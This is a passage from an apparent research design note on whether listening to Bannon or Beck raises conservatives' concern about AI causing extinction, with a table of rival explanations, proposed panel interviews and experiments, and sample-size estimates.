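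| Explanation | Regular followers of Bannon or Beck | Other conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Party loyalty | Little change, or a fall, while a Republican is president | The same |
| Competing cues | Concern about extinction rises | Concern falls, most among Trump's strongest supporters |
| Small audiences | Concern about extinction rises | Little change |
| Warnings about other harms | Worry about jobs, children or faith rises, but not about extinction | Little change |
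| Concern already high | Little change, because most were worried at the first interview | Room to rise |

Asking about programmes in the first interview matters because people may start to follow Bannon after they become worried about AI. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could recruit conservatives who don't usually listen and pay a random half of them to hear a month of episodes about AI.

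The repeated interviews would need roughly 300 regular followers and 300 similar conservatives to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the two groups, if people's answers are about as stable as in Annenberg's survey. If followers make up 5% of adults, an ordinary national poll would have to interview 6,000 people to find 300 of them, so recruiting them directly would be cheaper.

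It is too late for researchers to record what people thought before June 2025, but they could still start interviewing people before the next predictable burst of attention, such as the report that Trump's AI task force is due to deliver in February 2027.
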